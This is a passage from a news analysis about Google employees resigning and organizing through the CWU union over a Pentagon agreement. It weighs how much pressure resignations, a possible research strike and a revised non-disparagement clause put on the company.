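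Resignations put limited pressure on a company of this size. Axios notes that Google has absorbed past departures, although it calls Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis near-legendary figures within the company. Kirsch, Liguori, Turner and Mayrhofer were easier to replace than those two, and they left over several months. People who quit also can no longer vote in the union ballot or join later protests as employees. Liguori told Breese that she believed in fighting from the inside but could not keep doing it.

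Steinhorn disagrees that staff have lost their power. She writes that management has been "timid" about opposing the union, and much of Google's research and development takes place in the London office. The CWU has also raised the possibility of research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A strike would harm Google more than a letter does, and more quickly than a few resignations. But the threat is untested, and a strike large enough to do harm would need many people who have so far done nothing in public.

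The clearest gain since October is the change to the non-disparagement clause, which lets former employees describe what they saw with less fear of a lawsuit. The change required little of Google and did not change the Pentagon agreement. As of early December, no one after Kirsch and Liguori was publicly known to have resigned by name over the agreement, and Google had not announced any change to how it reviews military contracts.
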